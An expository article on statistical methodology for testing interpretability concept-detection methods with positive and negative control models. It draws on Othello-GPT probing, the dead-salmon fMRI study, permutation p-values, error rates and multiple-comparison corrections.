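# Testing concept-detection methods on models with known contents: positive and negative controls

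## What a concept test claims, and why it needs two kinds of control

A concept test takes a trained neural network and a named concept, such as the syntax of a sentence or the position on a game board, and returns a verdict or a score on whether the network has that concept. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside neural networks, need such tests because training produces millions or billions of numerical weights with no explanation of what they do. The tests can err, and one way to learn how often is to run them on networks whose contents the experimenter already knows. Networks that have the concept serve as positive controls, and networks that lack it serve as negative controls.

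An experiment with the board game Othello shows why concept tests need controls. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network on lists of Othello moves, giving it only the names of squares. They then trained a second, much smaller network to work out from the first one's internal state whether each square was empty, black or white. At the best layer, it got 1.7% of squares wrong, compared with about 47% for guessing "empty" every time. But the same kind of small network got only 26.2% wrong when applied to a copy of the Othello network with random weights, which had learned nothing. A short computer program can also calculate the board from the moves, so the small network may have done some of the calculation itself. It is therefore still unclear what the 1.7% error shows about the Othello network.

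The internal state consists of activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of a network computes from an input and passes to the next layer. The board position is a latent variable, meaning that it shapes the data by determining which moves are legal but is not recorded in it. A planted variable is a latent variable that an experimenter deliberately puts into the data or the network, and whose value the experimenter therefore knows for every input. Concept tests come in three broad families.

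A probe is a small classifier or regression that researchers train to predict a concept from a network's activations. They run the network on labelled inputs, save the activations at some layer, fit the probe to part of them and score it on the rest. Belinkov (2021), in the review *Probing Classifiers*, imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. The answer depends on what the score is compared with. Researchers have compared such scores with those from always guessing the most common label, from probes on simpler word vectors and from probes on randomised networks, and have used human performance as an upper bound.

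In an intervention, the experimenter changes a network's activations while it is running and records the effect on the output. They may delete a direction in the activations or hold it at a fixed value. In an interchange intervention, they replace an activation with the one from a different input. If the hypothesis about that activation is right, the output should change in a way they can predict.

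A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rewrites activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that each direction represents one concept. It is trained without labels. Researchers use labels afterwards to search the dictionary for a direction that is active on inputs with the concept and inactive on the rest, and in a large dictionary some direction may well fit by chance. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) warns that running 512 tests without a statistical correction inflates false positives. At the usual 5% threshold, 512 tests on pure noise would yield about 26 false positives.

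### Four meanings of "the model has the concept"

The phrase can mean that the information is in the input, that a probe can decode it from the activations, that training put it there, or that the model uses it. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the next.

The weakest of these claims is that the information is in the input. For many networks, the activations must then contain the information too. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) makes this argument for BERT, a widely used language model. Let S be a sentence, T a grammatical label and I the mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Processing can only lose information, so I(T; S) ≥ I(T; BERT(S)). But if every sentence yields different activations, one could in principle recover the sentence from its activations. That step cannot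 add information either, so I(T; BERT(S)) ≥ I(T; S). The two amounts are therefore equal, regardless of what BERT has learned about grammar.

Pimentel and colleagues assumed that no two sentences share their activations. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved the corresponding statement for the decoder-only transformers behind most current language models. The final activation is a very smooth function of the weights, so the weight settings at which two given prompts produce the same activation form a set of measure zero. Randomly initialised weights fall outside that set with probability one, and gradient descent does not move them into it. Deliberately rounding the numbers can break this guarantee. Billions of comparisons on six language models found no two prompts with the same activation. An untrained network of this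 kind therefore carries the full board position in its activations, just as a trained one does.

Decodability is a stronger claim because a probe of stated simplicity, trained on a stated amount of data, must be able to recover the concept. Under the definition in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025), a network contains a model of the world only if a function from a restricted class, often the linear functions, maps its activations to that model. Without the restriction, one could apply any function to the activations and call the result a world model.

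Researchers disagree about how strictly to limit a probe's complexity. Pimentel and colleagues argue that anyone who wants to measure information should use the best probe available, however complex, and that people who prefer simple probes are actually interested in ease of extraction, which still lacked a rigorous definition. Their measurements support the second claim. For the grammatical relations between words, they could extract at most 12% more information from BERT than from word vectors that ignore context, and for parts of speech, BERT yielded more information in only five of eleven languages. Some of the estimated gains were even negative, which is impossible in theory. This happened because the probes had learned from finite data. A real probe's score always depends on the probe and its training set as well as the network.

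A concept can be decodable from a model even if training did not put it there. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg call a world model "learned" only if no equally simple function can compute it directly from the input, and they show how easily that condition fails. Counts of which words occur together contain a rough linear map of gender or of countries and their capitals, so a linear probe that finds geography inside a language model may have found a property of text. A comparison with a randomly weighted network is also needed, because random layers mix their inputs, which can make a variable easier to decode than it was in the input without any learning. A concept could therefore pass the comparison with the input and fail the one with random weights, so a claim that training produced the concept needs both.

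The choice of comparison can also change the layers at which a property appears to be accessible. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) measured only what activations make predictable beyond a baseline of context-free word vectors, and found that parts of speech were accessible at deeper layers than earlier work had suggested.

Most readers take a concept test to claim that the network uses the concept, but decodability is poor evidence of use. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg describe a network whose activations have two parts. One part holds a perfect copy of the concept, but later layers read only the other part. Every probe succeeds on this network, even though the concept has no effect on its output. Their example of real use is a single neuron that tracked sentiment in a network trained on Amazon reviews. When its discoverers held the neuron at zero, the network wrote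 negative text, and when they held it at one, the text was positive. Some philosophers include use in the definition of representation. In Harding's account, which *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses, a pattern of activations represents something only if the system uses that information to perform its task.

Experiments on whether models use the properties that probes can decode have had mixed results. Belinkov reviews one in which changes guided by a probe improved a language model's handling of subject–verb agreement, and another in which removing grammatical properties that probes could read easily did not necessarily reduce the model's performance by much.

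Whether a control is positive or negative depends on which of these claims the experimenter is testing. The Othello network with random weights is a positive control for the information claim, a weak positive control for decodability (an error of 26.2% is well below 47%), and a negative control for the claim that training put the board there. The network with two separate parts is a positive control for decodability and a negative control for use, so a probe that returns "yes" on it is right if the experimenter is testing decodability and wrong if the experimenter is testing use. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg report heated conversations in which it was unclear what people were arguing about.

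### Hypotheses that no result could overturn

A statistical test rejects a null hypothesis, here that the concept is absent, when the data go against it. The rejection is informative only if some possible data would not have led to it. By the proofs above, the null hypothesis that the activations hold no information about the board is false for practically every transformer that receives the moves, trained or not, so a good enough probe with enough data will always reject it. Changing the network's weights therefore cannot produce a negative control for this test. One could only change the variable to something the moves do not determine, such as the colour of the player's shirt, but a difference between the results for the board and the shirt would reflect the rules of Othello rather than anything the network had learned.

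Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, see this as a general weakness of their field, which they think relies on attractive pictures and seldom states a null or alternative hypothesis. They illustrate how to fix it with neurons that respond selectively to one feature, such as curves. "Selective neurons are the foundation of network function" predicts nothing. "If selectivity matters, we should find selective neurons" makes a prediction but gives no baseline for how many would turn up by chance. A better hypothesis predicts that deleting such neurons will lower accuracy. Their strongest version adds that the damage should grow with a neuron's selectivity and affect images that contain the feature. It also includes a rival hypothesis, that the network relies on directions spread over many neurons, which predicts more damage from deleting those directions.

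Falsifiable predictions are useful, but one can fail either because the claim is wrong or because the method used to test it is poor. If deleting the curve neurons changes nothing, they may not matter, or other neurons may have compensated for their loss, so that the deletion could not reveal their role. To tell these explanations apart, we need to know how the method behaves when the answer is already known.

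### Two error rates

Let an experimenter run a test on a set of positive controls and a set of negative controls, and count the verdicts.

| | Positive controls (concept present) | Negative controls (concept absent) |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict "yes" | *a*: detections | *b*: false alarms |
| Verdict "no" | *c*: misses | *d*: correct rejections |

Sensitivity is *a*/(*a* + *c*), the share of positive controls that the test detects. The false-positive rate is *b*/(*b* + *d*), the share of negative controls in which it wrongly reports the concept. Other fields also use both kinds of control. *DoAtlas-1* (2026), a clinical AI project, checks whether its analysis recovers well-established medical relationships, and estimates its false-positive rate from pairs of exposures and outcomes that should be unrelated.

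A concept test needs both positive and negative controls. A test that always returns "yes" has a sensitivity of 1, and only the negative controls reveal that its false-positive rate is also 1. A test that always returns "no" makes no errors on the negative controls but misses every positive. Tossing a coin gives about one half for both rates. In general, a test that ignores the network has a sensitivity equal to its false-positive rate, so a "yes" from it is not evidence that the concept is present. A "yes" counts as evidence to the extent that positive controls produce it more often than negative controls do.

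*Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) describes an instrument that gave a negative result at a position where it could not have detected a signal. The positive control showed this by scoring lower than a random direction. Without that control, the negative result would have looked like a finding.

Sensitivity can also differ between two versions of one method. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026) examined TCAV, a method that tests whether moving a network's activations towards a concept changes its classification. The researchers' own version passed 11 of 16 matched positive controls, a sensitivity of about 0.69, while the version in a public software library passed none of the three they ran it on. Three is a small number, but the gap is a reason to report error rates for each implementation.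 The study also had a single negative control with shuffled labels, which did not distinguish between the methods, and one network is too few to estimate an error rate.

A low detection rate on a positive control counts against a test only if someone has checked that the control itself worked. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) deleted directions that should matter for predicting a given concept and checked whether its test detected the deletions. The test detected 79% and 100% of them at two layers of Pythia-160m, a small open language model, but only 7% at one layer of the larger Pythia-410m. At that layer, however, 93% of the deletions had harmed prediction of the concept less than they harmed prediction elsewhere, so the paper excluded the layer because the deletions had not worked as intended.

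### A dead fish and a games console

Neuroscience faced the problem of false detections before AI did. Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009), in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what the people were feeling. They then compared activity during the photographs with activity at rest in each of 8,064 voxels, or small volumes of tissue. Sixteen voxels passed the threshold of p < 0.001, including several in a cluster inside the brain cavity. About eight would be expected to pass by chance. After a standard correction for the number of comparisons, none passed, even at a much looser threshold.

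The salmon was a negative control for a common practice, which was to skip the correction for multiple comparisons. In the journal version, Bennett and colleagues reported that 193 of 260 relevant studies in the 2008 volume of *NeuroImage* had made the correction, as had 9 of 42 researchers at one conference poster session. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses the salmon as an analogy for similar artefacts in neural networks.

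A scanner that was switched off would also have passed the salmon test, because it would have detected nothing. The test can expose false alarms, but it can't show how many real effects a stricter threshold would miss. Bennett and colleagues acknowledged that the strictest corrections lose the most statistical power. In *Go Figure*, Taylor, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) argue that meaningful effects have fallen below corrected thresholds and disappeared from published images. Detecting such losses requires a brain, or something like it, in which the right answer is known.

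In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the usual methods of neuroscience to a system that engineers already understand at every level. The system was the MOS 6502, the chip family behind the Apple I and the Atari games console, in a simulation that reproduces all 3,510 of its transistors. They treated three video games, including Donkey Kong, as the chip's behaviours and removed the transistors one at a time. Removal had no effect in 1,565 cases and prevented every game from starting in 1,560. Removing some of the others stopped just one game. Those transistors carry out simple operations that the game happened to need, such as parts of an addition, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the chip has a Donkey Kong transistor.

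Jonas and Kording could check each result against the known answer. Some transistors responded strongly to the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, but none of the five they displayed had any direct connection with it. A method for inferring which parts of the chip influence which others correctly found that the registers affect the accumulator, but in one game it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. Another method, which compresses the activity of all the transistors into a few signals, recovered the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing. That is a success if the standard is whether these signals can be decoded, but Jonas and Kording thought they learned little from it about how the chip processes information.

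Jonas and Kording concluded that neuroscientists should first try their methods on complex man-made systems, though they granted that a processor differs from a brain in many ways. In concept tests, the control can be more like the system under study, because it can be a neural network with the same architecture. Small networks also take little compute to train, so an experimenter can make dozens with a concept and dozens without it, whereas Jonas and Kording had a single chip.

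## Designing and scoring a control study

In a control study, the experimenter measures a test's error rates first and turns to the network whose contents are in question, the target model, only at the end:

1. State the claim: that a probe can decode the concept, that training put it there, or that the network uses it.
2. Freeze the test, including the layer, the type of probe, its training data, the score and any rule for picking the best of several results.
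3. Build positive controls, negative controls and graded controls, in which the planted variable grows stronger step by step. Train each kind from several random seeds, the numbers that fix a network's initial weights and the order of its training data.
4. Use one group of controls to choose the threshold, the score above which the test returns "yes".
5. Run the test on a second group of controls and count its misses and false alarms.
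6. Apply the test, unchanged, to the target model.

### Controls that match the claim

The first step is to state the claim being tested, because controls for one claim do not measure errors about another. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* examined a common way of labelling the directions in a sparse autoencoder. A direction got a word as its label if that word came next more than four times as often when the direction was active as in the text overall. The method rejected all 16 null directions, including random and scrambled ones. The researchers then deleted 405 accepted directions, one at a time, from the networks they came from. The deletion harmed the prediction of the labelled word more than other predictions in only 45% of cases, against 0.5% for control directions of similar activity. The labels carried information, and the deletion test may have missed some real effects.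 But the null directions tested only whether a direction was associated with a word, so the method's success on them gave no error rate for the claim that the network uses a direction in the way its label suggests.

Fixing the test in advance stops the experimenter from adjusting it until the controls pass. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* wrote each pass rule into its code before the run it applied to, and for later rules it also printed a digital fingerprint of the text. The rules weren't registered with an outside body, and a fingerprint can't prove when someone wrote them. Still, readers can see that the first rule failed and that the researchers knew this when they chose the next design.

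The failure came from a faulty positive control. The study's main method was an audit in which an image generator strengthened one visible feature of a skin lesion, such as its pigmentation, and the researchers recorded which feature raised a classifier's output most. The positive controls were classifiers trained to recognise a single feature. For the feature called blue-whitish veil, the researchers trained a classifier on the quarter of images with the most veil and the quarter with the least. Almost every image had very little veil, so the two groups differed by only 0.33 standard deviations in that feature. They differed by 1.22 in blood-vessel structures, which the classifier apparently learned instead. The audit identified the blood vessels, and this counted as a miss under the rule. TCAV, the rival method, passed on the same control, but only because its example images came from the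 same faulty labels.

The researchers then paired images that differed strongly in one feature and hardly at all in the other six. The audit identified the right feature in all 16 classifiers trained on such pairs. However, the model that labelled those images had also supplied the labels for training the image generator, so a shared mistake could have made the control and the audit agree. With labels from a second model, the audit passed on all 12 controls for three features. The fourth feature yielded only 37 training pairs, fewer than the 50 the rule required, so the researchers counted it as not passed.

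Negative controls should resemble the positive ones in everything except the concept. The melanoma study used classifiers trained on the same images with shuffled diagnoses, one at first and 17 more in a later run. Graded controls vary the concept's strength. For example, the planted variable might determine 1% of the words in one training text, 5% in another and 20% in a third. If the test detects the variable only at 5% and above, a negative result on the target is evidence only against a concept at least that strong. When the planted variable is weak, the experimenter also has to check that the network learned it at all.

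### The trained model is the unit of replication

Sensitivity is a share of *models*, so the sample size is the number of separately trained models. Probing ten thousand positions in one network measures the probe's accuracy on that network to within about a percentage point, but provides no information about a network trained from a different seed. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of language models trained with random rewards, follows the same rule and notes that 200 evaluation questions are not 200 independent training seeds.

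The melanoma study's standard significance test treated each series of generated images as an independent observation. Across 18 classifiers trained on shuffled diagnoses, the test gave a significant positive effect in 13% of cases, at a threshold of 5%. These results were correct about those particular classifiers, which did respond to the images, but the responses were accidents of training and had nothing to do with melanoma. For the real melanoma classifiers, the main effect varied between training seeds with a standard deviation of 0.73, about as large as the margin of error that the study gave for a single classifier (0.72).

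The same reasoning applies to shuffling labels. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) deals with recordings of brain activity that researchers cut into many short segments. Its main analysis shuffles diagnoses between participants and gives all of a participant's segments the same new diagnosis. Shuffling segment by segment would treat one person as hundreds of independent people.

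A single control can also mislead. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) compared removing selected components from language models with removing randomly chosen ones. On Pythia 1B, the one random choice it had originally reported gave a score of 36%, but eight further random choices averaged 8%, close to the baseline of 4%. On OLMo 1B, the original choice turned out to be typical, which could not be known from one draw.

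Even separately trained models may not be fully independent. In the melanoma study, the four positive controls for each feature shared their training images, so the researchers treated the feature as the unit for validation. According to *Phantom Evidence* (Kamitani and Shirakawa, 2026), if every pair among n results has correlation ρ, the results carry as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.1, twenty controls are equivalent to about seven independent ones, and no number of controls is equivalent to more than ten. Varying the training data and architecture, as well as the seed, helps keep ρ low.

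### A p-value from null models

Null models also give the target's score a p-value. Run the frozen test on B null models, and let b be the number of null scores at least as high as the target's. Then

p = (1 + b) / (B + 1).

If the target lacks the concept and is otherwise like the null models, its score is equally likely to take any of the B + 1 places in the ranking, so it lands in the top k places with probability k/(B + 1). Setting k to the target's actual place from the top, b + 1, gives the formula (b + 1)/(B + 1).

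The target can rank no higher than first, so p can never fall below 1/(B + 1). That minimum is 1/21, or about 0.048, for 20 null models and 1/101, or about 0.0099, for 100. Once the target outscores every null model, a wider margin doesn't lower p any further. In the EEG study, two models separated patients from healthy participants with scores of 0.836 and 0.860, and both got p = 0.0099 because none of 100 shuffles matched either score. The melanoma study had only 18 null classifiers, so its minimum was 1/19, or about 0.053, and its researchers treated their comparisons as percentile checks rather than tests at the 5% level. A 19th classifier would have lowered the minimum to 0.05. *Gumbel based p-value approximations for spatial scan statistics* explains that a Monte Carlo test has a level of exactly 5% with 19, 99 or 999 null draws.

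The 1s in the formula are needed because b/B, the share of null models that did as well, gives too many false positives. Phipson and Smyth (2010) showed this in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*. Under the null hypothesis, b takes each value from 0 to B with the same probability, 1/(B + 1). With B = 20, b/B is at most 0.05 when b is 0 or 1, which happens with probability 2/21, so the false-positive rate is 9.5% instead of the intended 5%. The share can also be zero, and no correction for multiple tests can remove a zero. In their example from genetics, 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each would produce about 30 zeros even if no gene had any effect. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) later supplied the assumptions and proofs behind the formula.

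### What exchangeability demands

The ranking argument requires the target to be exchangeable with the null models under the null hypothesis. This means that if the target lacks the concept, randomly reassigning the label "target" among the B + 1 models leaves the joint distribution of their scores unchanged. Someone given the models without labels should be able to pick out the target only through the concept. The null models therefore need the same architecture, size, amount of data, length of training and search over settings as the target, and the experimenter must not have picked the target because it scored well. Equal average scores are not enough, because the spreads can still be very different.

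In the melanoma study, the original negative control first appeared to pass because its outputs varied much less than those of the melanoma classifiers. Its effect was only 0.023 times the typical effect in the melanoma classifiers, far below the researchers' limit of 0.25. But the standard deviation of its raw output on real images was only 0.12, compared with 2.1 to 3.4 for the melanoma classifiers. When the researchers divided each effect by the spread of that classifier's outputs, the ratio rose to 0.47 and the control failed.

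*SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) compares the changes caused by fine-tuning (further training) with the differences between repeated runs. It calls the use of unmatched models in this comparison the "borrowed-null error". For one later training stage of a public language model, the only candidate for a second run was a model with a different job, scoring answers, so the paper left that stage out of its main claim.

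The choice of null model also changes what a small p-value means. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, which applied the formula to probes on language models, lists several null models: randomising all the weights or just one block of them, rotating the activations at random, stopping training early, or shuffling the labels. A small p-value against random weights shows that the target differs from an untrained network, but that difference may have many causes besides the concept. A matched null is hard to obtain for large language models. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) notes that most have no versions trained from other seeds, and that the available models are not a representative sample of possible models.

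### Choosing the threshold

Lowering the threshold detects more positive controls but also produces more false positives. Plotting sensitivity against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under this curve equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive control scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. This area includes thresholds that nobody would use, so it can't replace the two error rates at the chosen threshold.

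The best point on the curve depends on how common the concept is and how harmful each type of error is. Let π be the prior probability that the target has the concept, and suppose a false alarm is r times as harmful as a miss. Lowering the threshold is worthwhile as long as each extra percentage point of false-positive rate raises sensitivity by more than r(1 − π)/π points. If π = 0.2 and both errors are equally harmful, sensitivity must rise by more than four points for each extra point of false-positive rate.

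Suppose the experimenter sets the threshold just above the highest of 20 null scores. By construction, the test then raises no false alarms on those 20 models. On a new null model, it will raise one with probability 1/21 on average, by the same ranking argument as before. But the true false-positive rate depends on which 20 models were sampled, and the chance that it exceeds x is (1 − x)^20. More than a third of experimenters (0.95^20 = 0.36) would therefore have a rate above 5%, and one in twenty would have a rate above 14%.

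Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study this difference between validity on average and validity for one particular reference set. They derive an upper limit on the false-positive rate that holds for all thresholds at once, so an experimenter can choose a threshold after looking at the null scores and still quote a valid limit. Using a second group of controls is a simpler solution.

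The melanoma study shows why null classifiers matter. Its original rule required only that the right feature rank first, and it would have accepted 4 of the 18 null classifiers as pigmentation detectors. The researchers then devised a better score: the gap between the right feature's effect and the next largest effect, divided by the spread of the classifier's outputs. This score separated the positive controls from every null classifier for two features and in 7 of 8 cases for pigmentation. The researchers designed it after seeing the results, so its error rates on new classifiers are unknown.

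### A worked example

Suppose a test, with its threshold fixed, detects the concept in 18 of 20 fresh positive controls and raises a false alarm on 1 of 20 fresh negative controls. Its estimated sensitivity is 0.90 and false-positive rate 0.05. The likelihood ratio of a "yes" is 0.90/0.05 = 18, so a model with the concept is 18 times as likely to get a "yes" as a model without it.

By Bayes' theorem, the odds after the verdict equal the odds before it times the likelihood ratio. If the experimenter gives the target a prior probability of 0.2, the prior odds are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. A "yes" with a likelihood ratio of 18 raises the odds to 0.25 × 18 = 4.5, which is a probability of 4.5/5.5, or about 0.82.

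That figure treats 1 in 20 as the true false-positive rate, which 20 models cannot establish. The exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) interval gives the range of rates compatible with the count. Its upper limit is the rate f at which one false alarm or none in 20 would have a probability of only 2.5%:

(1 − f)^20 + 20f(1 − f)^19 = 0.025, so f ≈ 0.249.

The lower limit is about 0.001. The same method gives a range of 0.68 to 0.99 for the sensitivity. If the false-positive rate is 0.249, the likelihood ratio of a "yes" drops to 3.6, the odds become 0.90 and the probability about 0.47, so a "yes" that looked fairly convincing leaves the concept about as likely to be absent as present.

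For a "no", the likelihood ratio is the miss rate divided by the rate of correct rejections, 0.10/0.95 = 0.105. The odds fall from 0.25 to 0.026, and the probability to about 0.026. Sensitivity matters more here, as the last column shows.

| Rates assumed | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Probability after "yes" | Probability after "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As observed | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.026 |
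| False-positive rate at upper limit | 0.90 | 0.249 | 0.47 | 0.032 |
| Sensitivity at lower limit | 0.683 | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.077 |
| Both at their worst limits | 0.683 | 0.249 | 0.41 | 0.095 |

The last row is pessimistic, since both rates are unlikely to be at their worst limits together. An alternative is to average over the uncertainty in each rate. If every value of each rate was equally plausible before the study, the next negative control has a 2/22 chance of causing a false alarm, and the next positive control has a 19/22 chance of being detected. A "yes" then has a likelihood ratio of 9.5, and the probability after a "yes" is 0.70.

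More controls reduce the uncertainty in the false-alarm rate, but slowly. Five false alarms in 100 negative controls would also give a rate of 0.05, with an upper limit of 0.113. At that limit, and with the sensitivity still at 0.90, the probability that the concept is present after a "yes" is 0.67. The prior matters just as much, and it can't be estimated from the controls. With a prior of 0.05 instead of 0.2, the probability after a "yes" is only 0.49, even at the observed rates.

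A test that raises no false alarms in n negative controls may still have a false-positive rate above zero, so its likelihood ratio is not necessarily infinite. If the true rate is f, the chance of no false alarms is (1 − f)^n. Setting this to 0.05 gives a 95% upper limit on f of about 3/n, known as the rule of three. For n = 20, the rule gives 0.15 and the exact limit is 0.139. With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a false-positive rate at the exact limit, the likelihood ratio is 6.5 and the probability after a "yes" is 0.62. To show with 95% confidence that the false-positive rate is below 5%, an experimenter needs 59 negative controls with no false alarms. For 1%, the number is about 300. The sparse-autoencoder labelling method rejected 16 null directions, which, even if they were independent, would be consistent with a false-positive rate of up to 17%. The limit also applies only to the kinds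 of null directions in the sample, which the researchers chose themselves.

### Measuring the false-positive rate instead of assuming it

In the worked example, raising the sensitivity from 0.90 to 1 would increase the likelihood ratio of a "yes" only from 18 to 20, while raising the false-positive rate from 5% to 25% would cut it to 3.6. Kamitani and Shirakawa build their argument on this asymmetry. They write T for "the claim is true" and C for "the result looks convincing", and argue that the strength of the evidence depends mainly on the denominator of P(C | T)/P(C | not T). People usually observe only C and guess the denominator. Kamitani and Shirakawa argue that this guess is often far too low and that experimenters should measure the denominator by running the analysis where the claim is false.

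Their main example is software that uses a brain scan to reconstruct what a person saw. An image generator trained on photographs produces realistic pictures whether or not the brain signal contributes anything, though a realistic picture seems impossible to produce by luck because there are so many possible images. In their illustration, a picture looks realistic with probability 0.95 if the reconstruction is genuine and 0.90 if it is not, a likelihood ratio of 1.06. If the reconstruction must instead identify the right picture among 100, the probabilities might be 0.9 and 0.01, a ratio of 90. An observer who assumes a one-in-N coincidence overestimates the evidence by log(N × P(C | not T)), where P(C | not T) is the actual probability of the result when the reconstruction is not genuine. They call this overestimate phantom evidence.

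Concept tests usually assume that a model without the concept would score at chance, so a probe with 80% accuracy on a two-way label is compared with 50%. But if a third of models without the concept also reach 80%, the likelihood ratio cannot exceed three. Kamitani and Shirakawa add that a negative control must go through the entire analysis, including any choice of the best result, because skipping that step underestimates the false-positive rate. They also want researchers to report which kind of absence they measured, since the rate may differ between shuffled labels and an untrained network.

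They concede that the mathematics is ordinary Bayesian inference and that careful researchers already run permutation tests, but reply that these tests often leave out the selection of results. They also acknowledge that their main case comes from their own research, and that their focus on the denominator assumes a sensitivity close to 1. Concept tests can fall well short of that, as TCAV did in the melanoma study. The table shows that the reliability of a "no" depends mostly on the miss rate, so the argument for measuring applies to positive controls too.

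### Many layers, many concepts

Testing many layers at once raises the same problem as testing thousands of voxels in the dead salmon. If a test has a false-positive rate of γ on each layer, and errors are independent across layers, the chance of at least one false alarm in m layers is 1 − (1 − γ)^m. With a 5% rate per layer, that chance passes 50% at 14 layers and reaches 71% at 24. Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the true figure is lower, but we can't calculate how much lower from this formula.

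The experimenter can solve this by repeating the whole search on every null model, recording each one's best score over all 24 layers, and comparing the target's best score with those. The p-value formula applies as before and needs no assumption about how the layers are related. A small p-value supports the claim that the concept is somewhere in the network but doesn't establish which layer holds it.

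The Bonferroni correction instead divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 24 layers, a layer passes only if its p-value is at most 0.05/24, or about 0.0021. The smallest possible p-value with B null models is 1/(B + 1), so no layer can pass with fewer than 479 null models. Holm's version applies the same threshold to the smallest p-value and looser thresholds to the rest. *Probe with Participation Trophies* applied it separately within seven groups of 10 to 150 tests each.

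An experimenter screening a long list of concepts may accept a few false alarms if they make up a small share of the accepted concepts. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls the expected share. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last place k where the p-value is at most k × 0.05/m, and accepts the concepts up to and including that place. With ten concepts and 20 null models, the smallest possible p-value is 0.048, which is above the limit for ninth place (0.045) but below the limit for tenth (0.05), so the procedure accepts either all ten concepts or none.

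Using the same null models for many tests also makes the p-values dependent, because a set with unusually low scores makes them all too small. Bates and colleagues proved that Benjamini–Hochberg still controls the average share of false discoveries when many new items share one reference set, which *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) also presents. But the false-positive rate of Fisher's method, which merges many p-values into one overall test, approaches 20.5% instead of 5% when there are three times as many new items as reference items. The proof for Benjamini–Hochberg covers many target models scored on one concept. It does not cover ten concepts in a single target, because each concept has its own list of null scores. In that case, the experimenter can put the ten scores on a common scale, take the highest for each null model, and compare the target's highest with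 those.

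## Models trained on simulated worlds

A researcher can plant a variable in training data by generating the data with a simulator, such as a program that plays random legal moves in a board game. Each run passes through a series of internal states and outputs a sequence of symbols. The network trains only on the symbols, usually by predicting the next one, while the researcher records the states, which are the planted variable. The researcher needs no human annotators to label the variable, and can change the rules and train another network. But the network is a positive control only if it learned the variable from the data, which requires separate evidence.

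### Othello-GPT

The best-known case is Othello-GPT. Li and colleagues generated 20 million Othello games by choosing legal moves at random and trained an eight-layer transformer on them. They trained a second network on games from a collection of about 140,000 championship matches.

"Emergent World Representations" checked that its networks had learned to play Othello before looking for a representation of the board inside them. An untrained network's top prediction was an illegal move 93.29% of the time. This fell to 5.17% after training on championship games and to 0.01% after training on random ones. Memorised games cannot explain the result, because a network trained without the games that began on a particular one of the four possible opening squares still predicted illegal moves only 0.02% of the time.

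They then trained linear probes and nonlinear ones (small two-layer networks) to label each square as empty, black or white. The table gives the lowest and highest error across the eight layers.

| Network | Linear probe, % wrong | Nonlinear probe, % wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 26.7–28.9 | 25.4–26.4 |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6–24.3 | 9.4–12.8 |
| Trained on random games | 20.4–23.1 | 1.7–11.3 |

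Li and colleagues tested whether the network uses its internal representation of the board by editing that representation. Leaving the probe fixed, they adjusted the activations until the probe's output for one square changed to a different disc. They repeated the edit at each later layer, because those layers otherwise tended to restore the original board. If the network uses the board, its top N predictions should then be the N moves that are legal on the edited board. In 1,000 test positions, the predictions contained 0.12 errors on average, compared with 2.68 without the edit. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, the edit reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. The network cannot have memorized the correct moves for these boards, because no training game could have contained them. Othello-GPT is therefore a positive control for testing whether a network uses a concept,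 as well as whether the concept can be decoded from its activations.

### Labels that hide the concept

Linear probes did only slightly better on the trained networks than on the random one, and Li and colleagues concluded that the network's representation of the board was nonlinear. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, took the same trained network and changed only the disc labels, from "black" and "white" to "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move. The best linear probe's accuracy rose from 75.0% to 99.6%.

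A little algebra explains the jump. Let *c* be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let *t* be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. Then *m* = *ct* is +1 when the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 when it belongs to the opponent, and *c* = *mt*. If the activations contain one direction for *m* and another for *t*, a linear probe can read either of them, but it can't multiply them to get the colour. It can still tell which squares are occupied, since that is a linear function of the moves. Discs cover about 47% of squares in this data, so a probe that found every disc and picked its colour at random would get about 23.5% of squares wrong, which is within the 20% to 25% range of the linear probes' error rates.

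Nanda and colleagues also showed that the network uses the directions they found. They changed a disc's owner by adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations, and the network's predictions then contained 0.10 errors on average, about as few as with the more elaborate edits of Li and colleagues. When they erased a disc, their method left 0.02 errors, compared with 0.11 for Li and colleagues' method.

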